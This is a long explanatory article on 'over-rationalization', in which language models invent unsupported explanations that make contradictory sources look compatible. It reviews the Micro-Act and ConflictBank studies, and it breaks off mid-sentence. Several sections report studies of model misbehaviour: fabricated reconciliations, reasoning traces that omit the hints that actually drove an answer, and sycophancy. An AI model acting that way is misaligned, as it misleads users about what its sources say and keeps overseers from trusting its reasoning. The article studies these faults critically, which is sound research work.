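# Over-rationalization in language models: treating contradictory evidence as equally valid

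## What a language model can do when its sources disagree

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, over-rationalize when they make contradictory pieces of evidence look compatible by building a justification that the evidence doesn't support. Huo, Li and colleagues (2025) named this behaviour in *Micro-Act*, a study of question answering. The large commercial chatbots now have search modes that fetch web pages and answer from them, as Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) note in *DRAGged into Conflicts*. Because web pages disagree, these chatbots often have to answer from contradictory evidence.

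### Memory, documents and the places they clash

A language model learns by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. Training stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers call what the model can state without a document its parametric knowledge. The answer it gives with no document in the prompt is its closed-book answer. Parametric knowledge is limited to what the training data covers, and it is much weaker on obscure people than on famous ones.

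Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the usual remedy. A search component takes a question *q* and returns fragments of text, *e*₁ to *e*ₘ, which are the retrieved evidence. The system places them in the prompt, and the model writes its answer with their help. Huo and colleagues write *M* for the model, *Kᵖ(q)* for its parametric knowledge about the question and *Kʳ(eᵢ)* for the content of a fragment, so that

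$$\mathrm{Ans}(q) = M\big(q \mid K^p(q), \{K^r(e_i)\}_{i=1}^m\big)$$

A language model that retrieves documents still uses its memory, so its answer depends on both. The formula doesn't fix how much weight each one gets.

In an invented case, someone asks a language model who employs Joan Petrie, an engineer. Its search returns a Dunmore College staff list that includes her and a news item that describes her as an engineer at Ashby Water. Neither page is dated.

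In their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) sort knowledge conflicts by where the two conflicting claims come from. The conflict between the staff list and the news item is between documents. If the search had returned only the news item and the model's closed-book answer was Dunmore College, the conflict would be between a document and the model's memory, the kind researchers have studied most. A conflict can also be within the model's memory. A model might answer "Dunmore College" when someone asks who employs Petrie and "Ashby Water" when someone asks where she works, because its training text contained both. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies of this kind of conflict.

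According to Xu and colleagues, a document usually contradicts a model's memory because the world has changed since training or because the document is false. These call for opposite responses. If Petrie changed jobs last spring, the model should give up its closed-book answer, but if the reporter got her employer wrong, the model should keep it. An undated news item looks the same in both cases. Conflicting sources are also common. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) cites a finding that 57% of web queries return paragraphs that contradict each other.

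### Five possible responses

Suppose the model has both pages in its prompt and a closed-book answer of Dunmore College. It can respond in five ways.

| Response | What the model answers |
|---|---|
| Follow a document | Ashby Water. |
| Keep to memory | Dunmore College. |
| Report both | The staff list gives Dunmore College and the news item gives Ashby Water. |
| Abstain | These pages do not settle who employs her. |
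| Reconcile | Dunmore College employs her and has lent her to Ashby Water. |

Which of these is right depends partly on the request. If the user wants a summary of the news item, the summary should include Ashby Water, whatever the model learned in training. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) accepted only the passage's answer on some tasks and only the model's own answer on others. When they supplied two passages without saying which to prefer, they expected the model to acknowledge the conflict and discuss each answer.

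How a model should respond also depends on why its sources disagree. Cattan and colleagues want it to prefer the newer page when the other is out of date, ignore a page that is probably false, and summarise the dispute neutrally when experts or studies differ. They want it to reconcile only when the answers are complementary, meaning that one person could accept them all.

A model can follow the document, and this has produced the most famous failures. In May 2024 a search engine advised its users to put glue in pizza sauce. Pham Van and Tran point out that the advice was faithful to a retrieved page, a joke in a forum thread. In the tests of *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still followed a contradicting document more than 97% of the time if they had not already committed to an answer of their own.

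A document in the prompt can sway a language model even when the model is told to answer from memory. Sun and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to rely only on its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it in a far-fetched way, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. When the prompt contains several documents, *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports a consistent bias towards the evidence that comes earlier, so listing the college page first could by itself change the answer.

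Pham Van and Tran give a system one point for a correct answer, subtract one for a wrong answer, and give zero for abstaining. An answer with probability *q* of being right then earns *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 points on average, so answering beats abstaining only if *q* exceeds one half. If the evidence makes Ashby Water 45% likely, Dunmore College 40%, and some other employer 15%, Ashby Water is the best guess, but giving it loses a tenth of a point on average, so the model does better to abstain. If a wrong answer loses more than one point, the threshold for answering is higher than one half.

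### When reconciliation becomes over-rationalization

Reconciling two statements means adding an assumption under which both are true. In Petrie's case, the assumption was a loan of staff. If the news item contains the sentence "Petrie is on a two-year secondment from the college", that explanation is based on evidence, and the model has simply read the item correctly. The model would be over-rationalizing if it gave the same explanation, word for word, without that sentence, because the explanation would then lack support.

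Huo and colleagues describe the behaviour as a tendency to find "complex justifications that make contradictory evidence appear compatible". Almost any two statements can be reconciled with enough assumptions. Petrie could hold two part-time posts, the college could own the water company, or there could be two engineers called Joan Petrie. Finding such an explanation is therefore very little evidence that it is true. A model that asserted without evidence that Petrie was on secondment would have over-rationalized, even if that happened to be true.

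Reporting both employers shows the user that the sources contradict each other, unlike over-rationalization, which hides the contradiction and leaves the user believing that the sources agree.

Over-rationalization is similar to several better-known faults. In one, a model silently follows a single source, for example by answering "Ashby Water" without mentioning the staff list. This differs from over-rationalization because the model doesn't try to show that the pages are consistent.

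Sycophancy is agreement with the user at the expense of the truth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) makes a cue from the user one of the conditions that define it, and *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) defines it, for factual questions, as changing an answer in response to the user's opinion. Over-rationalization can occur without such a cue, since the person asking about Petrie may have no view. The form of sycophancy closest to it is what *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) calls false balance, where a model hedges on a correct claim so as not to seem dismissive of people outside the conversation, but still presents the opposing views as opposed.

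Hallucination is the broadest of these terms. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it for overconfident, plausible falsehoods, which a model can produce even without documents or conflicting evidence. A model that invents a secondment to reconcile two pages is both hallucinating and over-rationalizing. But a model can also over-rationalize using accurate information, for instance by treating a real partnership between the college and the company as proof that Petrie works for both.

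*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines post-hoc rationalization as reasoning that a model constructs backwards to justify an answer it has already fixed. Over-rationalization depends instead on how the model handles the evidence, no matter when it fixed the answer. The same text can be both, as when a model is set on Dunmore College from the start and invents the secondment to explain away the news item.

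### Why researchers read the reasoning trace

A model that outputs only "Ashby Water" could have reached that answer in at least three ways. It may have ignored the staff list, or judged the news item to be more recent. It may also have reconciled the two sources by inventing a story in which Petrie lectures occasionally at the college while the company pays her salary. Each would get the same score on a multiple-choice test, so neither a right answer nor a wrong one shows whether the model invented a reconciliation.

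In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem. They asked models to summarise documents whose claims contradicted what the models had learned, and the models often altered the claims. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, it mostly argued in its written reasoning that the source was misinformation and then declined to report it. GPT-4o typically reasoned about structure and style and never raised the question of whether the claims were true. These models were overriding a source rather than harmonising two, so this is not over-rationalization, but it does show that summaries with the same defect can come with quite different reasoning.

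Researchers who want to tell such cases apart therefore read the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. If the trace contains the sentence "she is probably on secondment", a reader can check whether either of the two pages mentions a secondment. Huo and colleagues used traces to count cases of over-rationalization. The reader may be a person or an LLM judge, a second language model that labels the first model's outputs. An LLM judge also has parametric knowledge, and Sun and colleagues found that conflicts between that knowledge and the text under review bias its verdicts.

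A deeper problem is that a trace may not reflect what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that a faithful trace must have steps that bear on the conclusion, a conclusion that depends on those steps, and no important cause missing. It also asks that the reasoning be sound, though it allows that a model may simply reason badly. For Petrie, one could remove the secondment from the trace and have the model answer again. If it still answers "Ashby Water", the secondment probably didn't affect the answer, and something else did, perhaps the order of the pages.

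Traces fail such standards often enough to matter. In one kind of test, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt and check whether the model acknowledges using it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, though they cite other researchers' warning that these tests can overstate the problem. Explanations addressed to the user disclose less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases where a misleading hint had influenced the answer, across twelve openly available reasoning models. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace but not in the visible reply, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. A trace is therefore more likely than the reply to reveal a hint's influence, but it can still omit it.

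In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted hints, which are artificial. They asked whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X, and looked for models that reliably answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. Up to 13% of question pairs showed this pattern, depending on the model, but the share was well below 1% for some models that reason at length. The researchers call this post-hoc rationalization, but their evidence for that label is only preliminary, because a change of wording might also lead a model to recall different facts.

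A model generates its answer after its reasoning trace and with the trace in view. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) pointed out that this order doesn't prove the trace affects the answer, but interventions show that it can. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) let models write a trace from one version of a passage, then swapped in a version with a different answer. Models that continued from the old trace repeated its outdated conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of cases, even though the contradicting passage was in the prompt. An invented secondment, once written into a trace, could carry through to the answer in the same way.

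How far to trust a trace may depend on how much the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model could not do the task without it. A model hardly needs written reasoning to look up an employer, but it might need it to weigh two long, complicated biographies. A count of over-rationalization in traces therefore measures how often a model *writes* an unsupported reconciliation. Some of those reconciliations will not have affected the answer, and the count misses any that affected an answer without appearing in the trace.

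## The 2025 experiment that named over-rationalization

Huo and colleagues came across over-rationalization while testing Micro-Act, a prompting method that splits the comparison between a document and a model's memory into small steps. Their paper, which proposes the method, appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025. They compared Micro-Act with older prompts on questions that contain a knowledge conflict. In the reasoning traces, they noticed that models sometimes tried to "support all contradictory information as equally valid". They named the behaviour in a short passage of their results and counted it in an appendix. Many of the gaps in the evidence exist because they hadn't designed the experiment to study this behaviour.

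The 2025 experiment tested conflicts between a retrieved document and the model's parametric knowledge, not between two documents. Its definition of over-rationalization assumes that the evidence is contradictory. If a document and a model's memory are compatible, a reasoning trace that treats them as compatible is correct. The results therefore depend heavily on how the test questions were constructed.

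### The models, the questions and the prompts

All the questions were multiple choice. Huo and colleagues drew 1,000 questions for each of three types of knowledge conflict from the benchmark *ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Misinformation conflicts involve a false fact, temporal conflicts involve a difference in date, and semantic conflicts involve a difference in who or what a name refers to. Another 2,000 questions came from two sets in KRE (Knowledge Robustness Evaluation).

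The KRE dataset comes from *Intuitive or Dependent?* (2023), which studied how well models keep to facts that a prompt contradicts, and whether they favor the prompt or their memory. According to a comparison by Su and colleagues, KRE has 11,684 items, all of them misinformation. All of Huo and colleagues' findings on temporal and semantic conflicts therefore come from ConflictBank.

They tested four models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-3.1. The simplest prompt, which they call end-to-end, contains the evidence, the question and the options, and the model must answer with a letter and no explanation. The few-shot prompt adds three worked examples, two of which have answers that go against the evidence. In one of these, the passage links rabbit hunting with drinking rum, the question is why a man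 got some rum, and the answer given is that a worker fermented sugar cane.

The chain-of-thought prompt has the model reason step by step before giving the letter, and self-ask has it break the question into smaller ones. A comparative prompt has it answer once from the document alone and once from memory alone, then make a final choice. The end-to-end prompt produces no reasoning trace, so researchers can't look for over-rationalization there.

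The strongest of the older prompts was generated knowledge prompting (GKP), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022 for commonsense reasoning. It calls the model twice. The first call contains only the question and the instruction "Generate some knowledge about the input". The second contains the question and its options, the retrieved evidence, and the text from the first call, labeled as the model's own knowledge. It also includes a warning that the evidence and this knowledge may conflict, and instructions to act as a detective who "MUST find out which side is more reliable", think step by step, and then answer with an option's letter.

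If asked who employs Joan Petrie, the model might first write that she is an engineer at Dunmore College. It would then receive that sentence alongside the news item about Ashby Water and have to choose which to use.

GKP makes over-rationalization easier to see but may also make it more common. With the end-to-end prompt, a model can follow the document without stating what it learned in training. With GKP, the prompt contains both statements, and the model's answer has to account for both. The generated statement may also be false, since a model's memory can be unreliable even for facts it once learned. When Su and colleagues trained Mistral-7B further on text with one altered claim for every two original ones, its share of original answers fell by 37.6%.

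Order may matter too. GKP always puts the retrieved evidence before the model's own statement, and Su and colleagues found that models are sensitive to passage order, with larger models tending to favour the later passage.

Requiring the model to choose the more reliable side causes a different problem when the document and the generated statement are both true. Neither is less reliable, so a model that recognizes this has still failed to do what the prompt asked.

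### How ConflictBank makes a conflict

Su and colleagues started from Wikidata, the public database of facts that volunteers maintain, as it stood in April 2024. Each fact links a subject *s* to an object *o* through a relation *r*. They added short descriptions of the subject and the object, which gives

$$(s,\ r,\ o,\ s_d,\ o_d)$$

In the example the researchers print in full, *s* is Anne Hathaway, *s_d* is "American actress", *r* is receiving an award, and *o* is the Primetime Emmy Award. They used the 100 most frequent relations and kept only one fact for each pair of subject and relation.

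To create a conflict, they replaced the object with another of the same kind, *o′*. Hathaway's Emmy became a Hugo Award, a prize for science fiction. They also gave temporal conflicts a start and an end date, *T_s* and *T_e*, and semantic conflicts a new description of the subject, *s_d′*.

| Conflict type | Altered fact | What the passage describes |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | $(s, r, o', s_d, o_d)$ | The actress wins a Hugo for her first novel. |
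| Temporal | $(s, r, o', s_d, o_d, T_s, T_e)$ | The actress takes up writing and wins a Hugo on 20 April 2033. |
| Semantic | $(s, r, o', s_d', o_d)$ | An American writer called Anne Hathaway wins a Hugo. |

The dates are always in the future, so they can't clash with anything a model has learned more recently. A language model, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, then wrote a passage supporting each claim, in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news report. Its instructions for the false claims were to make up events and interviews as needed.

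Su and colleagues first filtered out passages in which the model had refused to write. They then used an entailment model, a program that assesses whether one text follows from another, to remove passages that didn't support their claim. Finally, they used a classifier to remove altered passages that didn't seem to conflict with the original. They started with 2,863,205 facts and ended with 553,117 questions that had a usable passage of every type.

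Whichever passage it sees, the model must answer the question "Which award did Anne Hathaway receive?" The options are the Hugo Award, the Primetime Emmy Award, the PEN/Faulkner Award for Fiction, and "uncertain". Only the Emmy, the original fact, counts as correct.

### Both passages are often true

The semantic passage describes a different person with the same name as the actress. Su and colleagues designed it this way to imitate names that refer to more than one thing. The worked example in their instructions is Franck Dupont, a French politician who sits on the municipal council of Zouafques. The altered claim makes him governor of Taraba State, so his description becomes "Nigerian politician". A model that writes that there seem to be two Franck Duponts has inferred how the item was made, rather than invented an explanation.

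Temporal passages are also compatible with the original fact, since Hathaway could win an Emmy in 2010 and a Hugo in 2033. Here an attentive reader can use the date to find the right answer, because someone who asks today which award she received can't mean one from 2033. But the passage describes the 2033 ceremony in the past tense. A model that takes this at face value would conclude that she has received both awards, though it can choose only one of them as its answer.

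The misinformation passage doesn't strictly contradict the claim that Hathaway won an Emmy, because one person can win both an Emmy and a Hugo, and the passage mentions her established career as an actress. The Hugo is the wrong answer because she never won it. Comparing the two passages won't reveal this, so a model needs prior knowledge of it or some reason to doubt the claim.

The same is true of many ConflictBank questions, because people can have several employers, positions, memberships and awards. The passage that supports Hathaway's Emmy also credits her with an Academy Award and a Golden Globe, but the benchmark accepts only the Emmy because it keeps one fact per relation. Answers do exclude each other when the relation allows only one, as with the network that first broadcast a programme.

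Su and colleagues had five volunteers check the conflicts by reading 200 examples each, and the volunteers found only one ambiguous case. The original claim in that case was that Daniel Rousse worked for the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal, and the altered claim was that he worked for the Technical University of Liberec. In the altered passage, he earns his doctorate at Liberec, takes part in several research projects there, and later becomes a professor in Montreal. A reader could fairly conclude that he worked for both. Su and colleagues kept the item because they judged that the overall conflict remained.

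Only one case in 200 was ambiguous, which suggests that people see most of these pairs as conflicting. But the volunteers may have judged whether the passages gave different answers to the question, which is a weaker test of conflict than whether both could be true.

Another of their experiments suggests that models can tell the two facts apart. Su and colleagues gave models the original and the altered passage together. They measured how often a model kept to its original answer with the memorization ratio,

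$$M_R = \frac{\mathrm{OAR}}{\mathrm{OAR} + \mathrm{CAR}}$$

where OAR is the share of original answers and CAR the share of substituted ones. LLaMA3-70B had a ratio of 67.52%. When the researchers added a year to the temporal questions and a description of the subject to the semantic ones, the ratio dropped to 8.31%.

The researchers conclude that a model is more likely to trust a text that is specific and detailed. If the added details matched the altered passage, as their wording suggests, a simpler explanation is that the question had changed. "Hugo Award" is the correct answer to a question about Anne Hathaway the American writer. In that case, LLaMA3-70B was giving each question the answer that fitted it, as a good reader would.

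*Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) criticises ConflictBank for reducing conflicts to binary factual mismatches. The answer options have the same limitation, because a model can't answer that the actress has an Emmy and the writer has a Hugo. "Uncertain" is arguably the best answer to the semantic question, but it counts as wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the questions are clearer than this makes them look. Huo and colleagues had ten annotators answer questions from every dataset to check that their samples were representative. The annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa above 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They would be unlikely to agree so well if they found the questions hopelessly ambiguous. However, the researchers don't report whether the annotators saw the altered passages, without which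 the question about Anne Hathaway could refer to only one person.

### Counting the traces

To measure over-rationalization, Huo and colleagues took 600 ConflictBank questions, 200 each on misinformation, temporal conflicts and semantic conflicts. They examined the traces that models wrote with GKP and with Micro-Act, and counted those in which the model rationalized contradictory facts in its step-by-step reasoning. All the models did this more often on temporal and semantic conflicts than on misinformation, and it was more common with GKP than with Micro-Act. This evidence is direct because it comes from what the models wrote, not from their scores.

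The researchers attribute the difference between types to how visible the conflict is. They argue that a false fact openly contradicts what the model learned in training, whereas a temporal or semantic conflict is less obvious, so both sides look reasonable.

But the temporal and semantic passages are compatible with the original fact by design, so a careful human would reconcile them more often too. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so it can't show which is right. To find out, someone would have to read the traces and mark whether the passages supported each reconciliation. A trace with "these are two different people" would count as correct on a semantic item. A trace with "the actress also writes under another name" would count as over-rationalization, unless the passage mentioned it.

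It's also unclear which models Huo and colleagues counted. In the text, they name LLaMA-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini, but in the caption to their chart they name LLaMA-3.1-8B and LLaMA-3.1-70B. GPT-4o is in neither list, even though their claim that a more capable model over-rationalizes more often is about GPT-4o.

The researchers also don't explain how they labelled the traces. The labeller could have been one of the researchers, several people, or an LLM judge. Labellers could disagree on borderline cases, such as a trace containing the sentence "Hathaway is known as an actress, but she may have written a novel as well." One labeller could call that a rationalization, and another could call it a reasonable doubt that the model went on to resolve. The researchers give no measure of agreement between labellers, so readers can't tell how much the rates depend on who did the labelling.

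The samples are fairly small as well. If the true rate were *p* for two conflict types, the measured rates from 200 questions each would differ by chance, with a 95% margin of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{200}}$$

That is 9 percentage points when *p* is 30% and almost 10 when it is 50%. A smaller gap between two types would be weak evidence that they really differ.

### The case of Paul Eugène Gillon

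Huo and colleagues discuss one example in detail. The question is "What position does Paul Eugène Gillon currently or formerly hold?" They describe Gillon as a French politician. One of the two conflicting sources connects him with Norway and an appointment in 2010, and the other with France and a recent appointment. The researchers say both dates can seem reasonable, which makes it hard for a model to rely on either source.

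With Micro-Act, the model reaches the answer counted as correct. It first separates the two disagreements, 2010 against "recently" and Norway against France. It then reasons that the majority view places Gillon in France, and that a recent appointment is more likely than one in 2010, which would mean a very long time in the post. It concludes that Gillon was recently appointed in France and picks the matching option.

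The appeal to a majority is hard to justify when there are only two sources, a retrieved passage and the model's memory. If the model wrote several statements from memory and counted each one, it counted the same source several times. Even a real majority would not rule out a second man with the same name. Most writing about Anne Hathaway concerns the actress, but that doesn't show that there is no novelist with the same name.

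The argument about the length of the appointment is worse. The question covers positions that Gillon holds "currently or formerly", so he could have taken a post in 2010 and left it two years later. The phrase isn't evidence about Gillon, because Su and colleagues used the same template for everyone whose Wikidata entry lists a position. The template would also fit a deputy who died in the nineteenth century, for whom neither 2010 nor "recently" could be right. The argument leaves out when Gillon lived and which office he held, the two facts that would settle the matter.

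Both sources are probably true in this item too. Huo and colleagues use it to illustrate temporal and semantic conflicts. ConflictBank's temporal items have future dates, so an item about 2010 should be semantic, and the move from France to Norway closely resembles Franck Dupont's move from France to Nigeria. If the item is semantic, the Norwegian politician is a different Gillon. A model that wrote "these may be two people" would have interpreted the item correctly, but a labeller could have counted its trace as over-rationalization, and if it then answered "uncertain", it would have been marked wrong.

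The successful trace rejects one source instead of reconciling the two, so it isn't over-rationalization. But the evidence supports its reasons for doing so no better than it would support an invented reconciliation. The trace gets full marks because the test scores only the final letter.

### Does over-rationalization lower accuracy?

Huo and colleagues say that over-rationalization makes GKP perform worse. On ConflictBank, GPT-4o-mini answered 2.77% of 3,000 questions correctly with the end-to-end prompt and 17.53% with GKP. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options.

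A model that gave its memory and the document equal weight would not do this badly. If it picked one of the two at random, it would be right half the time. If it also chose "uncertain", or the unrelated fourth option, on a share *u* of the questions, its accuracy would be

$$\frac{1-u}{2}$$

To score 2.77% in this way, the model would have had to pick one of those two options on about 94% of questions. Alternatively, it may have nearly always chosen the answer in the false document.

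For the end-to-end prompt, the likelier explanation is that the model followed the document. When Su and colleagues gave models only the altered passage, all twelve had memorization ratios below 50%, and Qwen1.5-4B chose the substituted answer about 97.5% of the time. The remaining 2.5% or so is close to GPT-4o-mini's 2.77%. Their method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the four answer letters, without any written reasoning, so it measures which source a model follows and can't detect over-rationalization.

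Giving up may be a bigger problem when the model reasons in writing. Huo and colleagues analysed Micro-Act's errors on 1,000 questions from all five datasets. In 63% of the errors, a complicated context led the model to answer that it didn't know or couldn't determine the answer. In the other 37%, it relied too heavily on the retrieved evidence. The analysis has no category for over-rationalization, but the larger group could include cases of it, since a model that has reasoned that both sources are right may have no basis for choosing between them. Some errors in that group may also be sensible responses to questions with two good answers.

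Comparing the prompts doesn't suggest that reconciliation is the main problem either. GKP gives a model both statements and lets it reconcile them, and GPT-4o-mini scored nearly 15 points higher with it than with the end-to-end prompt. Over-rationalization may still have lowered GKP's score, but writing down the model's knowledge and reasoning about it raised the score by more.

How large could the cost be? Let *r* be the share of traces that over-rationalize, *a₁* the accuracy of those traces, and *a₀* the accuracy of the rest. The overall accuracy is then

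$$A = r\,a_1 + (1-r)\,a_0$$

Huo and colleagues report overall accuracy, and rates of over-rationalization for some models, but they don't split accuracy by whether the trace over-rationalized. Without that split, over-rationalization could have lowered accuracy a lot or not at all. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of GPT-4o-mini's GKP traces over-rationalized. If those traces were as accurate as the others, over-rationalization made no difference to accuracy. If they all led to wrong answers, the others must have been right 25.0% of the time, which is the overall accuracy of 17.53% divided by 0.7. Making the over-rationalized traces as accurate as the rest would then raise overall accuracy by about 7.5 points, and GPT-4o-mini would still do no better than guessing.

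The researchers did find an association between over-rationalization and lower accuracy across conflict types. The older prompts did especially badly on temporal and semantic conflicts, the types where more traces over-rationalized. But Su and colleagues found that models given only the altered passage also follow it more readily for those two types than for misinformation, which would lower accuracy even if the models never tried to reconcile conflicting evidence. The answer key would lower it further by marking "uncertain" wrong on questions about two people with the same name.

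With Micro-Act, the difference in accuracy between conflict types nearly disappears. In one of Huo and colleagues' tests, its accuracy was 26.1% on misinformation, 27.9% on temporal and 24.9% on semantic conflicts. This fits their view that Micro-Act reduces over-rationalization where it is most common, but Micro-Act could also produce this result by making models less inclined to follow the document.

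A better test would compare traces within a single conflict type, using only questions whose two answers can't both be right. Even then, harder questions might lead to more reconciliations and more errors without the reconciliations causing the errors. Removing the reconciling sentence and having the model answer again, as with Petrie's secondment, would test whether the reconciliation contributes to the errors.

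## When two conflicting statements can both be true

"Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" look contradictory, but both can be true if she buys it for her colleagues as a daily chore. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, use this example to argue that reconciling statements is a useful skill that research on language models has neglected. Most earlier work, including Huo and colleagues' experiment, has models decide which statement to accept, whereas Chan and colleagues had them look for an explanation under which both are true. Their study measured the ability that a model misuses when it over-rationalizes, but not over-rationalization itself, because they told the models to reconcile the statements.

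People habitually reconcile conflicting statements. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2015), in *Domino effects in causal contradictions*, describe their 2011 experiment, in which participants read that anyone a viper bites will die, and that a viper bit someone who survived. Participants more often suggested an antidote or heavy clothing than concluded that viper bites aren't always deadly, and they also preferred these explanations when they saw all the options side by side. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, asked 62 people to explain similar inconsistencies. Of the explanations the researchers could classify, 83% changed or dropped the general rule and kept the specific fact.

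*Hidden conflicts* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) reports five studies in which people who had explained an inconsistency then had more trouble detecting it. The preference for explaining may still have been sensible in these experiments, because participants had little reason to suspect that a statement was false. A model that reads web pages often has reason to suspect that some of the statements it reads are false.

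### What counts as a reconciling explanation

Chan and colleagues built their task on natural language inference, a standard exercise in which a person or model reads a premise *p* and a hypothesis *h* and labels the relation between them. The labels are defined more loosely than in formal logic. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis most likely true, "contradiction" if the two are extremely unlikely to be true together, and "neutral" otherwise.

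The task starts from a pair that an LLM judge *J* has labelled a contradiction. The model must write an explanation *e* that meets two conditions:

$$J(p + e,\ h) = \text{entailment} \qquad \text{(effective)}$$

$$J(p,\ e) \neq \text{contradiction} \qquad \text{(coherent)}$$

Here *p* + *e* is the premise followed by the explanation. An explanation succeeds if it is both effective and coherent.

Suppose the premise is that Cassie hates coffee and the hypothesis is that she buys one every day. The explanation "Her colleagues send her out for their coffee every morning" is both coherent and effective. "She enjoys the walk to the café" is coherent but not effective, because she could take the walk and buy nothing. "She has come to love coffee and buys one every day" is effective, but it contradicts the premise. Without the coherence condition, a model could reconcile any two conflicting statements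 by denying one of them.

The pairs came from a dataset in which 100 people had labelled each of 1,599 pairs. Chan and colleagues took the 275 pairs most often labelled "contradiction". For the test, they used the 195 of these that their judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, also classified as contradictions.

None of the 275 pairs had a unanimous verdict, and on average only 62 of the 100 people saw a contradiction. In one pair, the premise is that the National Football League semifinals are set, and the hypothesis is that "they" couldn't disclose when the dates would be set. Seventy people called this a contradiction, but the organisers might have fixed the dates and promised not to announce them yet. The researchers deliberately chose disputed pairs, so there was often a good explanation of how both statements could be true. Their results don't show what models do with two statements that can't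 both be true.

### How well models reconcile

Chan and colleagues tested 13 models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 families. Each model did the task twice, once answering directly and once after writing a reasoning trace ("thinking"). Some of their success rates follow, with model size in billions of parameters (B) where public.

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
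|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 11.28% | 16.41% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 18.46% | 33.33% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.33% | 40.51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.62% | 51.28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.10% | 54.36% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 45.64% | 47.18% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 35.38% | 62.05% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 62.05% | 62.56% |

Larger Qwen models mostly did better, except for a dip at 4B when the models answered directly. The skill that over-rationalization uses therefore seems to grow with model size, but even the best model failed on more than a third of the pairs.

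Models failed mostly on effectiveness, which fell as low as 18%, while coherence ranged from 66% to 91% across models and modes. Small models that answered directly sometimes repeated phrases from the two statements, or wrote something fluent that left the contradiction in place. Their low scores therefore reflect failed attempts to reconcile the statements, not caution.

Thinking raised the success rate of all 13 models, but longer thinking was associated with failure. Among explanations written after a trace, doubling the output length was associated with 44.3% lower odds of success, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 36%. The comparison controls for the model and for the pair's difficulty, measured imperfectly by how many people had called it a contradiction. Some of the association may therefore still come from hard pairs that take longer and fail more often. The researchers also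 found cases of what they call overthinking. Two Qwen traces contained a workable idea after 6% or 7% of the text, but the model kept redrafting for thousands of tokens (word fragments).

To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 104 explanations themselves. The judge's agreement with them was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance) of 0.392 for one and 0.374 for the other. The two researchers agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.427. On the 79 explanations where they gave the same verdict, the judge matched them 82.3% of the time.

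That figure makes the judge look better than it is, because most of the 79 explanations failed. The precision and recall that Chan and colleagues report imply that the judge passed 21 of them, including nine that both people had rejected, and that a judge that rejected everything would have scored 78.5%. The success rates in the table are therefore rough, though probably not meaningless. The rates changed little when the researchers used gpt-5.6-sol as the judge, and Gemma rejected at least 94% of the explanations they had written to sound relevant but explain nothing.

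### An explanation can work without being true

One premise describes a group who slept in a cave and cooked all their food in a single large clay pot. The hypothesis is that they used multiple pots. With thinking enabled, gpt-5.6-sol explained that the pot wore out several times over the years and the group replaced it each time. The judge passed this, and it is a good answer as an exercise in imagination, but the premise contains nothing about a pot wearing out. If a user had asked how many pots the group owned and two sources had disagreed, the same explanation would have been over-rationalization.

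Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they score how an explanation relates to the two statements, not whether it is true or supported. They divide inference to an explanation into two stages, generating candidates and selecting among them, and test only the first. They expect a system in real use to check its candidates afterwards, for example by retrieving more documents. Over-rationalization is roughly what happens when a model generates candidates but doesn't go on to select among them.

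The prompt also limits what the results show. It tells the model to write a single sentence that reconciles the pair, with no option to answer that the statements can't both be true. The success rates measure how well a model can reconcile statements when asked, and a model that does this very well could still seldom do it unasked.

The researchers also used the task to train Qwen3.5-2B in a pilot. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An explanation lost a point if it contradicted the premise, or if the premise and explanation together contradicted the hypothesis. A coherent explanation that left the hypothesis open scored zero. An effective explanation scored half a point if the premise left the explanation open, and a full point if the premise entailed the explanation.

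The full point looks like a safeguard, because it favours explanations that have support in the text. For a real contradiction, though, a consistent judge could hardly ever award it. Whatever the statements are,

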